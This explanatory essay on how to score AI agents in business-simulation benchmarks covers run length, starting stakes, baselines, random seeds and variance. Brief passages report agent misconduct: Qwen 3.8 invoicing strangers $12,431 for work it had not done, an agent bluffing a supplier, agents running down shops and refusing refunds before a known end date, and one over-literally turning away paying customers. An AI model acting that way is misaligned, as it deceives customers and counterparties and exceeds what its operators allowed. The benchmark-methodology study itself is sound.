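If an advertising campaign costs $600 and brings in $100 a week, an agent that buys it is $200 down after four weeks, breaks even after six, and is $4,600 up after a year. An agent that does nothing stays at zero, so it wins a four-week test.

Every simulated economy has a minimum run length below which doing nothing scores better than making a good investment. *AutoVend* (2026), another benchmark for vending agents, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. No run in E-Commerce Bench received any revenue before day 15, so a two-week version would have shown every active agent at a loss. A tester can find the minimum by working out how long the slowest worthwhile investment takes to pay for itself, and should then run the simulation for several times as long.

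The unit used to set the length of a run also matters. The first Vending-Bench limited messages instead of days, so an agent that checked its work carefully got through less of the year, and one that gave up early paid fewer daily fees. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that closed its business and wrote to the FBI sold nothing but finished with $476, more than the average for four other models, including GPT-4o, which on average sold 258 items and finished with $335. Vending-Bench 2 fixes the number of days, so every agent that stays in business pays the same total rent.

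A fixed last day creates a different problem if the agent knows the date. Unsold stock and customers' goodwill will be worthless to it after that day, so it has good reason to stop ordering, clear the shelves at any price and refuse refunds. Some of this is competence, since the agent is responding correctly to the rules. But its last few weeks will mislead a buyer about how it would run a shop indefinitely.

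The rule for valuing unsold goods can determine which run scores best. The first Vending-Bench counted stock at its wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson examined the ten runs of their two best models and found that only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. A different run had the highest net worth, because Claude had kept ordering new products while goods piled up in storage. Under the current cash-only rule, that run would have made a loss. A reasonable compromise is to value stock at what a clearance buyer would pay, since wholesale price overvalues goods that may never sell, and a value of zero ignores that a continuing business could still sell them.

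Testers can also hide the last day. They might draw it at random from between day 330 and day 400 and tell the agent only that the run will last about a year. All agents should get the same last day, however. In an economy where money grows by 20% a month, an extra month raises the final balance by 20%, so drawing a separate date for each run would favor some agents by luck. An easier option is to keep the known last day and also publish the balances from a month or two earlier, before the agent has much reason to run the business down.

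Tests with real money are the most likely to be too short, because people have to supervise them. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had any revenue, so ranking them by final balance would have meant ranking them by how little they had spent. That score would have favored sleeping, which almost every agent chose to do for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

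Qwen 3.8 was more active, and sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided them all, but Qwen would have come first if a few people had paid. A score based on money needs a rule, written before the test starts, about which income doesn't count.

### Make Me a Million-Bench

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs launched 15 real businesses for its benchmark Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five each, with $1,000 of starting capital per business, and had 77 hours to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email among what each business received. The agents had to think of their own products, and each had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They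 could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy.

All 15 businesses lost money. The ranking was by average profit, and the model that came first had sold nothing.

| Model | Average profit | Median profit | Worst business | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 | 11 | $698 |
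| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 | 1 | $128 |

The mean, median and geometric mean of the final balances all give the same order. Fable drops to last if the agents are ranked by their worst business. Ranking them by revenue puts Fable far ahead and Astra last.

Each model's average loss depends heavily on one business. Same Day Funeral Programs lost $503, half of the $1,013 that Fable's five businesses lost in total, and Gathered Portrait accounts for 57% of Astra's losses. Even if these losses were bad luck, leaving out each model's worst business would keep Astra ahead, with an average loss of $48 compared with about $128 for Fable.

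That lead may be due to chance. Andon Labs published the profit of every business, so the uncertainty is easy to calculate. Fable's five results have a standard deviation of $171, which divided by the square root of five gives a standard error of $76.5. Astra's standard deviation is $95 and its standard error is $42.7. The standard error of the gap between their average profits is the square root of 76.5² + 42.7², or about $88.

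Astra's lead over Fable is $113, or 1.3 standard errors. If the two models were equally good at this task, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in four. Fable's $54 lead over Neon is weaker evidence, at 0.6 standard errors. Only Astra's $167 lead over Neon is strong evidence of a difference, at just over three standard errors.

Running more businesses would reduce the uncertainty, but it wouldn't change what the score rewards. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank for 77 hours would have beaten all 15. Astra came close to doing that. According to Faisal, it spent just $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept any website's terms of service for them, and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it took the 24-hour delivery rule too literally. Faisal quotes Andon Labs attributing the win to Astra "calculating that doing nothing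 was the most profitable strategy".

If Astra worked this out from good evidence, it deserved first place, since knowing when not to spend is part of running a business. However, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs added that the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. A pessimist will win any test too short for anyone to make a profit, but would miss profits in a market where they were available.

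A longer test would not necessarily have favoured Fable, either. Its funeral programme business had the highest revenue in the test, $338 from two sales, but still lost the most, so it must have spent about $840. All 12 sales in the benchmark came through Google Ads, and Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's adverts led to a purchase, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's 11 sales therefore took about 650 clicks. At a 4% conversion rate, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at Fable's average price, about $1,640 in revenue. Fable's businesses spent roughly $1,710 in total, so they would still have fallen just short of breaking even. Unless Fable learned to sell more per click or to advertise more cheaply, extra weeks would only have added to its losses.

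## Adjusting for starting resources and for how hard the economy is

Every business in Make Me a Million-Bench began with $1,000, so ranking the models by average balance, profit or percentage return gives the same order. When agents start with different amounts, the order can depend on which of three adjustments the tester makes:

profit = final balance − stake

multiple = final balance ÷ stake

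log growth rate = ln(multiple) ÷ length of the run

Profit compares agents fairly when extra starting money sits unused, so that an agent that starts with $500 more also ends with $500 more. The multiple, which is the final balance divided by the starting balance, is fair when every dollar earns the same return, so that doubling the starting money doubles the final balance. The log growth rate relies on the same assumption as the multiple and ranks single runs of equal length in the same order, but it can also compare runs of different lengths. If all agents start with the same amount, using the multiple doesn't distort the comparison. Fan and colleagues report their results as multiples, with the best model at about 14.

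The multiple, final money divided by starting money, suits betting on past events almost perfectly. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), agents bet on the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League at the odds bookmakers really offered. Those odds stay the same however much an agent bets, so an agent with ten times the money can place the same bets at ten times the size. The score is the logarithm of the multiple. The agents started with £220, and Grady and colleagues could display the results as if they had started with £100,000 without changing any percentage, although a real gambler with that much money might move the odds.

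*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) found nearly the opposite in a simulation of Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents managed jobs and businesses. Twenty of the agents were given 5,000 rupees each, and after 311 time steps they still had 96.7% of the money. Subtracting the gift would therefore remove almost all of its effect, while dividing by it would make the recipients look like bad managers. The recipients were chosen at random, so a difference in skill is an unlikely explanation.

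A vending machine is somewhere in between, because extra money helps only until the machine is selling all it can. If ten times the starting money gave ten times the final balance, GPT-6 Astra would turn $5,000 into about $155,000 on Vending-Bench 2. That is more than twice what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make from the usual $500.

### Two agents with different stakes

Take the earlier example of mixed growth, 20% a month up to $2,000 and a flat $400 a month after that, and suppose that a fixed stocking rule achieves it. Over a year, the same rule gives these results:

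| Stake | Final balance | Profit | Multiple | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $3,759 | $3,259 | 7.5 | 2.02 |
| $1,000 | $5,279 | $4,279 | 5.3 | 1.66 |
| $2,000 | $6,800 | $4,800 | 3.4 | 1.22 |
| $5,000 | $9,800 | $4,800 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The rule's skill is the same in every row, but its multiple falls by almost three quarters as the stake rises. Profit is a better measure, though it still makes the rule look worse when it starts with a small stake.

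Suppose agent A turns $500 into $3,500 and agent B turns $5,000 into $10,500. B has the higher profit, $5,500 to $3,000, but A has the higher multiple, 7.0 to 2.1, and the higher log growth. By the table, B did better, because it finished $700 above what the rule makes from the same stake, while A finished $259 below. Ranking by profit also puts B first here, but it can put the wrong agent first. If A had finished with $5,000, it would have beaten the rule by $1,241, more than B did, but B would still have had the higher profit.

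A tester can draw a *stake-response curve* by running the same rule at several stakes and plotting the final balance against the stake. Profit is the fair adjustment if the curve rises by one dollar for each extra dollar of stake, and the multiple (final balance divided by stake) is fair if the curve is a straight line through zero. In this example, each extra dollar between $500 and $1,000 adds about $3 to the final balance, and each dollar above $2,000 adds exactly $1, so neither adjustment works over the whole range. The tester should instead compare each agent's final balance with the curve at the same stake.

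A fixed rule needs no language model to make its decisions, so the tester can usually run it many times at each stake. Running at least one agent at several stakes also helps, because a rule that always orders 100 cans a week will make extra money look useless even where a good agent could use it. One agent may also do better with little money and another with plenty, in which case no adjustment gives a single ranking. Giving every agent the same stake avoids most of these problems, but the result then applies only to that stake.

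### What counts as a large stake

A $500 stake is generous in an economy with no running costs but tight in one that charges $50 a day. The negotiation test *TERMS-Bench* (2026) first gave its agents $50,000 and no operating costs, and all of them survived. A revised version cut the stake to $100 and charged about $11 a period, so the stake would cover only nine of the 50 periods. GPT-4o-mini then went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Each model had only four sessions, but the first version could not have shown any difference in survival.

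The retail simulation *Market-Bench* (2026) bases each retailer's starting money on the size of the market. Its suppliers offer goods worth 300,000 at base prices to 20 retailers, and each retailer starts with 1.5 times an equal share, or 1.5 × 300,000 ÷ 20 = 22,500. If the designers add goods or retailers, the formula keeps the agents' total buying power in proportion to the goods on offer, which makes different versions of the economy easier to compare.

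Adjusting for starting resources does not make economies equally hard, and a harder economy can affect one agent more than another. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran a simulated shop with small, medium and large product ranges. Moving from the small range to the large one raised Gemini 3 Flash's average net worth from 3,512 to 5,676 but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 14,090 to 11,272. Pro's average fell from about four times Flash's to about twice, so applying the same difficulty correction to both models could not make each model's results match across the two versions.

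### Unequal roles and positions reached during a run

Some economies give the participants different roles. The 60 scripted sellers in *Business Arena* start with anything from $5,000 to $1 million, and the larger ones also carry more products and pay higher overheads. If AI agents took over these roles, adjusting only for starting money would miss those other differences. A tester could run the same fixed rule in every role and compare each agent's result with the rule's result in that role. Rotating the agents through all the roles would be fairer, but it would take more runs.

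A comparison that begins in the middle of a run treats each agent's position at that point as its starting stake. Suppose agent C has $4,000 at midyear and agent D has $2,000, and both earn another $2,400 by December. The rule in the table would also earn $2,400 from either position, so on this evidence the two agents managed the second half equally well.

But C may have been $2,000 ahead because it found a cheap supplier in March. Adjusting for the midyear balance would then remove the effect of C's skill along with any luck. The multiple would even put D ahead, by 2.2 to 1.6. A tester who wants to know which agent is better over the year should adjust only for what the agents received at the start.

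Adjusting for a midyear position is reasonable when the question is how well agents handle it. Business Arena can save a run and let different models continue it from the same day, with the same market, files and conversation history, so that no model is scored on the first half. However, each model inherits notes and programs that another model may have written, and some models may use these better than others.

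### Scoring between two reference points

Even with equal stakes, a final balance of $10,000 means little to someone who does not know how easy the money was to make. A common remedy is to place the agent on a scale between a weak baseline and a strong reference:

score = (agent − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline)

An agent that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. The currency cancels out, and so does the starting stake if every agent had the same one. Within one economy, the choice of baseline and reference changes the agents' scores but not their ranking, because the formula subtracts one constant from every agent's average and divides by another.

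**Doing nothing** is the simplest baseline. KellyBench requires agents to place at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays but allows penny bets, so an agent that bet a penny each time could lose at most £1.20 of its £220, or about 0.5%. GPT-5.4, the best model Grady and colleagues tested, lost 8% on average. In Business Arena, an idle agent would pay $200 a day for 30 days and finish with $74,000 of its $80,000. Six of the 15 models averaged less than that. Beating this baseline may still take very little skill in an easy economy.

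**A tuned fixed rule** is harder to beat. The strongest strategy written by Business Arena's designers made $436,195, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488. On a scale where doing nothing ($74,000) is 0% and this strategy is 100%, Gemini scores (188,488 − 74,000) ÷ (436,195 − 74,000), or 32%. The strategy uses only information that the agents can also see, but its designers had built the market, whereas the agents had to learn how it worked during the run. The designers also compared several strategies in the same world, so the winner's result will partly reflect how well it happened to suit that world. A tester can reduce this problem by tuning the rule in some worlds and reporting its results in others.

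Fixed rules also vary widely in performance. In separate Business Arena experiments, a rule that priced goods from their full costs and adjusted to sales averaged $144,069, while one that priced them close to their purchase cost averaged $35,697. A claim that an agent "beats a simple rule" therefore means little without a description of the rule.

**An estimated ceiling** may be one that nobody has reached. GPT-6 Astra scores 24% on Vending-Bench 2 with the stake as the baseline and the $63,000 estimate as the reference. It would score 38% if the true limit were $40,000. Chen and colleagues also estimate a ceiling far above their best model's result. These estimates are useful evidence that models can still improve on a benchmark, but they should not be quoted as human performance unless a human has played.

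Some ceilings depend on information the agent lacks, such as future demand, so even a perfect agent might not reach them. A ceiling is easier to set for negotiation, because the designers can program what the other side will accept. In *TERMS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the feasible profit, a fixed rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

### MerchantBench and its three humans

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with a fixed rule and with human players. Each ran an online shop for a simulated year, choosing from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders a product, the simulation immediately buys it from a supplier with the shop's cash, and the customer's payment arrives only after delivery. Refunds, late shipments and bad reviews lower the shop's rating, and a very low rating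 cuts its orders by 90%.

The shop starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and it can list at most 50 products at once. Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models three times with each of two harnesses, ReAct and Hermes, for a total of 48 year-long runs. ReAct is a minimal loop in which the model thinks and uses tools. Hermes adds planning, code execution and a way to save useful procedures. Seven of the eight models earned more with Hermes.

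Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes was the best-performing agent, with average net assets of 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human average of 217,610 yuan. None of the three human participants had run an online shop before. Each played a single simulated year through a dashboard over five calendar days.

The humans were therefore beginners, and experienced merchants might have done much better. But there were only three, so one unusually good player could have raised their average a lot. If one had earned twice as much as each of the other two, the median would be about 163,000 yuan, and the best agent's result would be 36% of that.

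The agent's average is uncertain too. Its three results had a standard deviation of 55% of their mean, which gives a standard error of about 19,000 yuan, or 9% of the human result. This average was also the highest of 16, so it probably benefited from luck. With ReAct, the same model averaged only 20,660 yuan.

The humans took 8,311 actions over the year, compared with 1,366 for the best agent, and sold almost five times as much at a lower profit margin. Many agents became less active as the year went on, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the gap. Staying active would not have closed the gap by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct was active almost all year and took 7,257 actions, but made only 40,890 yuan.

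The fixed rule also checked the shop every day. It dropped any product that had not sold for a week or had supplier problems, and filled the gap using keywords from a daily market report. It averaged 24,480 yuan, more than six of the 16 combinations of model and harness. Including this rule in the comparison changes the headline figure considerably, and so does switching to log growth:

| What is compared | Best agent as a share of the humans |
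|---|---|
| Final net assets, as published | 27% |
| Profit | 26% |
| Profit above the fixed rule's | 18% |
| Log growth | 70% |
| Log growth above the fixed rule's | 41% |

The 70% comes from comparing an agent that multiplied its 3,000 yuan by 20 with humans who multiplied theirs by 73. A shop with 50 listings will eventually have more cash than it can use, so its money can't keep compounding at the same rate, and the 70% is not a fair summary. The 18% seems the most informative because it leaves out what a short program could have earned without a language model.

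### Combining economies with different units

*EcoGym* contains three economies. It scores a shop by net worth, a freelance worker by income, and an online platform by its daily active users. Of the 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most users (1,572) but came fifth in the shop. As a freelancer it earned 61, while GPT-5 Mini earned 2,991.

Adding these scores together would mean adding money to people, and the ranking could change if the money were in a different currency. One alternative is to average each model's three ranks. Another is *min–max scaling*, which applies the formula above with the worst model as the baseline and the best as the reference. A third is to divide each score by the best one and take the geometric mean. Applied to EcoGym's published scores, the three methods place four of the models as follows:

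| Method | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1st | 2nd | Joint 5th | 3rd |
| Min–max scaling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Geometric mean | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 8th |

Sonnet falls to eighth under the geometric mean because its freelance income is tiny. Only the three models that earned nothing as freelancers rank lower. Ranks have the opposite weakness, since they ignore the size of a gap. Min–max scaling stretches every economy to the same range, so the worst platform and the worst shop both score 0, even though the platform had two thirds as many users as the best one and the shop had about a twenty-fourth of the best one's net worth.

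Min–max scores also depend on which other models are tested. Sonnet scores 0.12 in the shop, but the same performance would score 0.26 if Gemini 3 Pro were left out of the comparison. Fan and colleagues chart the strongest model from each of seven developers on seven measures, and scale each measure by the best and worst results among all 18 models they tested. The shapes in their chart would therefore change if another model set a new best or worst result.

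Using a fixed rule as the baseline and human players as the reference in every economy would solve this problem. EcoGym has human results only for the platform, because the other two economies would take people several hours. Three experts practised for 15 minutes, played for about 45 minutes, and averaged 1,404 users, fewer than Sonnet. In MerchantBench, beginners with five days to play made more than three times as much as the best agent. A score relative to humans partly measures how much time the humans had, and averaging such scores over several economies would hide this. Until all three economies have comparable references, separate results are more useful than a combined score, although all three methods rank Gemini 3 Pro first and Gemini 3 Flash second.

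## Setting random seeds for the world and for the model

Comparing an agent with another agent, a fixed rule or a human player is fair only if they all face the same economy. Testers arrange this by using the same seed for each. A *world* is one version of the economy, with the weather, customers and mishaps that one seed produces.

The seed fixes only the random numbers that the simulation program generates. It usually doesn't affect the language model being tested, which samples its words on the provider's computers.

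### Variation that a seed cannot remove

Some testers try to remove randomness from the model's answers by setting its *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. At zero, it should always pick the most likely word, so the same input should always give the same answer.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, checked whether it does. They had three open-weight models fix reported bugs in real software, using the 500 tasks in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark. Each model worked with two harnesses and at two temperatures, its usual one and zero. Each of these 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

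The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of each combination's ten runs. Most researchers run an agent only once per task, so a new model that leads by two points may be no better than the old one.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six comparisons and rose in four, for example from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B with the simpler harness. With ten runs each, the rises could be chance. Rounding errors are one cause of the remaining variation, because they depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

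Temperature zero also made one model much worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same harness. A tester who chooses zero for repeatability may test a weaker agent whose results still vary.

Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference typically came at the fifth token (a word or word fragment) at the usual temperature and at the 56th token at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote 93 identical tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

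Most differences in wording are probably harmless, and Bjarnason and colleagues chose that pair as an illustration. They also expect longer tasks to vary more, which is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

All of this evidence comes from coding, where early luck does not earn an agent money to invest. Each score also averages 500 tasks, whereas a simulated business is more like a single task, and luck affected single-task results much more. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result varied between attempts on 37% of the tasks.

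A perfect seed for the model would make a run end with the same balance every time, but that balance would still be only one of many the model could have reached. Fixing the model's random draws helps a programmer find a bug. A tester who wants to know how good the agent is should run it more than once with the model at its usual settings.

### Giving each random event its own number

The economy's random numbers are easier to control, but using the same seed is not enough. Suppose a program takes all its random numbers from one list, which begins 0.62, 0.08, 0.91. A low number means few customers or a quick delivery. Agent A does nothing on Monday, while agent B orders some cola, so the program draws a delivery time for B.

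| Next number on the list | Used in A's run for | Used in B's run for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Monday's customers | Monday's customers |
| 0.08 | Tuesday's customers (very few) | Delivery time of the cola |
| 0.91 | Wednesday's customers | Tuesday's customers (very many) |

Agent B has a busy Tuesday and agent A has a quiet one, although ordering cola doesn't affect how many people walk past. From Tuesday onwards, the two agents are in different worlds despite having the same seed.

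*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same fault in disease models. If a vaccine prevents one person's infection, the program no longer draws that person's incubation time, so the next person in line gets a different random number and the vaccine seems to affect a stranger. Each scenario's average over many seeds is still correct, but comparing two scenarios seed by seed no longer makes sense.

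The traditional remedy is to use a separate list of random numbers, or *stream*, for each kind of event, with one for demand, one for deliveries and one for shocks such as a supplier's failure. An extra order then doesn't change the random numbers used for demand. Chen and colleagues do this in their startup simulation, where an agent that pays for market research always discovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever else it has done.

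Within a stream, however, an extra delivery still shifts the random numbers used for all later deliveries. Buffalo and colleagues therefore recommend calculating each number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customers, 14 March". The same seed and label then always give the same number, no matter how many other draws the program has made.

If the label for a delivery time contains the supplier and the date, two agents that order from that supplier on the same day wait equally long. If it contains the supplier and a count of the agent's orders, each agent's third order takes the same time whether it is placed in March or June. The date is the better label if delays come from storms and strikes, and the count is better if they come from the supplier's carelessness. A label should never include anything the agent can change for other reasons, such as its bank balance,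 because the draws would then shift again.

Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo test. In a business simulation, the tester would add an action that uses up a random number but has no effect on the business, then run a fixed rule with and without it. If the weather or sales differ between the two runs, the extra draw has changed which random numbers other events receive. Passing the test does not prove that every event gets the right number.

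### Dividing the runs between worlds

Once the random numbers are in order, the tester can plan the runs:

1. Draw a set of seeds before testing any agent, so that nobody can pick worlds that suit a favourite.
2. Run every agent in all of those worlds.
3. Use several worlds, because any single one may be unusually kind or harsh.
4. Repeat some runs in the same world, to find out how much the model itself varies.

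Suppose an agent plays *m* worlds and completes *r* runs in each. If world luck and model luck simply add up, the uncertainty of its average balance is

variance of the average = world variance ÷ *m* + model variance ÷ (*m* × *r*)

Any additional run shrinks the second term, whether it uses a new world or repeats an old one, but only adding worlds shrinks the first. If a tester runs an agent a million times in a single world, they will have a very precise estimate of how it performs there but still won't know whether that world was a lucky one.

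Say that world luck has a standard deviation of $3,000 and model luck one of $4,000. Variances add, so a single run has a variance of 9 million + 16 million = 25 million, and a standard deviation of $5,000. A tester who can afford 12 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Worlds | Runs in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $3,215 |
| 2 | 6 | $2,415 |
| 4 | 3 | $1,893 |
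| 6 | 2 | $1,683 |
| 12 | 1 | $1,443 |

With the total fixed at 12, the second term is the same in every row, so the best plan is always to use as many worlds as possible and run each one once. YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, did this with one run on each of three seeds, whereas Chen and colleagues ran each model three times on a single seed.

A tester who uses one world may not notice the problem. The 12 balances in the top row differ only because of model luck, so their standard deviation will be about $4,000. Dividing by the square root of 12 gives an apparent standard error of $1,155, which makes the least reliable plan in the table look like the most precise.

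If each world is run only once, world luck can't be separated from model luck. Separating them takes at least two runs in the same world. For example, an agent might finish with $9,000 and $5,000 in one world, $12,000 and $10,000 in a second, and $3,000 and $7,000 in a third. The gap between the two results in each world comes from model luck.

The variance of two runs is half their squared difference, which gives 8 million, 2 million and 8 million for the three worlds. The average, 6 million, estimates the model variance. The worlds' average results are $7,000, $11,000 and $5,000, which have a variance of 9.3 million. Part of that is model luck that remains after averaging two runs, equal to the model variance divided by two, or 3 million. Subtracting it leaves 6.3 million for the world. Both kinds of luck therefore have a standard deviation of about $2,500 here, although three worlds are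 too few to be sure.

Testers can better decide what to change if they know how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the world. If most comes from the model, the agent is erratic, and its owner should expect similar surprises in a real shop. If most comes from the world, comparing agents in the same worlds will help a lot. A reasonable compromise is to run most worlds once and repeat a few. Testing a fixed rule across many worlds also helps show how much variation comes from the world, because the rule has no model luck. However, it may be more or less exposed to world luck than an agent would be.

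### Comparing two agents in the same worlds

Using the same worlds for every agent is known as *common random numbers*. If a world has a rainy summer that costs both agents $2,000, the loss disappears when the tester subtracts one balance from the other. The tester should calculate the difference in each world first, and then average the differences. If the two agents' balances have the same variance and each agent runs once in each of *m* worlds,

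variance of the average difference = 2 × variance of a single run × (1 − correlation) ÷ *m*

The correlation measures how much the two agents tend to do well in the same worlds. If each agent gets separate worlds, the correlation is zero, and with the numbers above and 12 worlds, the standard error of the difference is $2,041.

If the agents share their worlds and each world affects both equally, the correlation between their results is 0.36, because world luck makes up 9 million of the 25 million in variance. The standard error falls to $1,633. With separate worlds, the tester would need about 19 runs per agent instead of 12 to get the same precision. Sharing worlds cannot reduce the error further here, because each agent still has its own model luck.

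Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, reports much larger gains in a simulated economy of 100 households. Sharma compared tax policies that a learning program had developed with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the policy's goal and the outcome measured. When the policy aimed at both growth and equality, treating the 44 runs as 22 pairs narrowed the range of plausible effects on output per person tenfold.

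Language-model agents will probably gain far less, because with a model from an outside provider the seed fixes only the simulated world. In Sharma's simulation, the seed also fixed how the program learned, and Sharma suggests that both versions settled into similar tax systems when given the same seed.

The gain also fades as the agents' choices lead them into different situations. Both agents start with $500 and an empty machine, so the weather affects them in the same way at first. By July, one may sell ice cream and the other hot soup, so a heatwave helps the first and hurts the second. A supplier's failure affects only agents that buy from it, and later events don't affect an agent that has already gone bankrupt.

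If such differences reduce the correlation from 0.36 to 0.1, the standard error in the example rises from $1,633 to $1,936, which removes most of the benefit. With a correlation of −0.2, the standard error would be $2,236, higher than with separate worlds. Buffalo and colleagues warn that unsynchronized random draws can also make the correlation negative. A tester can estimate the correlation from the results, but the estimate will be rough with only a few worlds.

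Shared worlds are still the sensible default, since they guarantee that no agent gets an easier set than another. But evaluators need more than one world, because a world with a hot summer may suit the ice-cream seller in particular, and neither subtracting scores nor repeating runs in that world will remove the advantage.

### E-Commerce Bench

E-Commerce Bench controls its simulated world more tightly than most benchmarks. It contains 6,886 products and 576 suppliers, based on data from Alibaba's shopping sites. The program calculates a product's daily sales by multiplying its category's usual sales by factors for price, season, weekends, promotions, events and the shop's reputation, then reduces the result if the shop stocks too many similar goods. It rounds fractional sales up or down using a random number that depends only on the seed, the product and the date, as Buffalo and colleagues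 recommend.

A program decides whether a supplier accepts an offer, makes a counter-offer or walks away. Its random draws depend on the supplier, the product and how many times the two sides have negotiated over it, so the same sequence of offers always gets the same answers. Each supplier has a hidden lowest price for each product. One quoted ¥149.81 for an item that sells for about ¥199.75, and would have accepted as little as ¥101.27. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds that overcharge, deliver too little or send defective goods.

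Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each in this one world. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, turning ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best and lost almost nothing to fraud, but finished in the middle overall.

| Model | Average final assets | Standard deviation | Bankrupt runs | Share of purchases from frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
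| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 0 of 5 | 18.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 0 of 5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥689,000 | 2 of 5 | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 0 of 5 | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 of 5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | ¥111,000 | 0 of 5 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | ¥165,000 | ¥134,000 | 0 of 5 | 9.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 4 of 5 | 20.1% |

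The 57-fold gap between Qwen3.7-Max's best and worst runs was extreme. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the best run typically made 2.8 times as much as the worst. The smallest ratio was 1.55, for Kimi K2.6.

The published averages and standard deviations for all 18 models suggest that roughly 70% of the variance among single runs comes from differences between models and roughly 30% from differences between runs of the same model. GPT-5.5 accounts for more than half of that 30%. Fan and colleagues are therefore right that the choice of model matters most, but the claim that differences in outcome come entirely from the agent's policy is wrong for single runs.

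Five runs settle some comparisons in this world but not others. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 is 3.8 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. Fable's lead over GPT-5.5 is 0.3 standard errors, so their order is unknown.

A little randomness in the simulated world also remains in the suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times, and an agent often has to spot a fraud from the wording. The published results do not show how much this matters. Running a fixed rule that ignores the messages several times would measure the effect of the delivery times but not the wording.

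The larger problem is that all 90 runs took place in the same world, so *m* is 1 in the formula for the average. On 15 January of every run, a winter storm doubles the demand for food, cuts the demand for fashion to 30% of normal and slows all deliveries. January was already the hardest month, when 49 of the 90 runs had their lowest bank balance. A model that tends to open a fashion shop first will suffer from the storm in all five of its runs, and the standard deviations in the table will not reflect this. If the storm came in October, the same model might rank higher.

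### Repeatability and realism

Fan and colleagues gave up some realism for more control. When sales follow a fixed formula, an agent never has to keep spare stock for unexpectedly busy days, although deciding how much to keep is a large part of running a shop. Testing prices may also be easier than in a real shop, where sales might rise after a price cut by coincidence.

This sacrifice was largely unnecessary, because demand can be unpredictable to the agent and still repeatable for the tester. The program could draw each day's customers from the seed, the product and the date, as it already does for rounding. Every agent run with the same seed would then face the same busy and slow days.

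The conflict is harder to avoid with suppliers. A supplier run by fixed rules responds to offers but not to arguments, so a bluff about a rival's price, like the one that got Claude Opus 5.5 cheaper soda in Vending-Bench 2, would have no effect by itself. Real suppliers respond to arguments, but a language model playing one can be too easy to manipulate. For ranking agents on how well they run a business, it seems better to use fixed rules for the supplier's decisions and a language model to write its messages. Testing persuasion requires a supplier whose decisions can be changed by arguments, and more runs to average out the variation in those decisions.

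### Tuning to known worlds

Developers can also tune their agents to a fixed world that anyone can download. They might train a model on records of earlier runs, or keep adjusting its instructions until the score goes up. The agent may then learn when the storm comes and which suppliers are honest without getting better at running a shop.

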